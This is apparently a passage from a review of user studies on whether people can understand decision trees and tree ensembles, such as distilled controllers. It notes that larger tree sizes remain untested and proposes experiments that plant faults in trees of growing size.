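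People can answer questions about large models correctly with visual tools, though not always quickly. In *VisRuler* (2021), 12 volunteers, all with at least a master's degree, used a visual tool to answer questions about ensembles of trees. The two slowest questions took about six minutes each on average, and almost all the answers to them were correct. In *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025), two domain experts explored a random forest with a similar tool. Both relied heavily on its view of a single tree, which they found more familiar and easier to understand than the other views.

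### Sizes that remain untested

Piltaver and colleagues showed people trees with at most 11 leaves, and Chen and colleagues showed them trees with at most 16. Distilled controllers have hundreds or thousands of nodes, and exact conversion of trained networks has produced trees with between 39 and 7.6 million nodes. Lage and colleagues remark that nobody would find a tree of 5,000 nodes as interpretable as one of five, which is surely right, but these experiments don't establish where between those sizes people stop understanding the tree. *ReShap* (2026) has 50 people infer the actions of a tree that plays Ms. Pac-Man, but it uses only one tree, so it can't measure the effect of size either.

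Chen and colleagues suggest that people could understand a very large model by dividing it into modules and reading one at a time, but they leave this to future work. The experiments last at most about an hour, whereas an engineer responsible for a controller might study its tree for weeks. Researchers could test whole-model understanding directly by planting a fault in trees of 10, 100 and 1,000 leaves and measuring how often people find it. To test Lipton's objection, they would have to give people the same function as a tree and as a network, at increasing sizes, and see whether the network ever becomes easier to understand.
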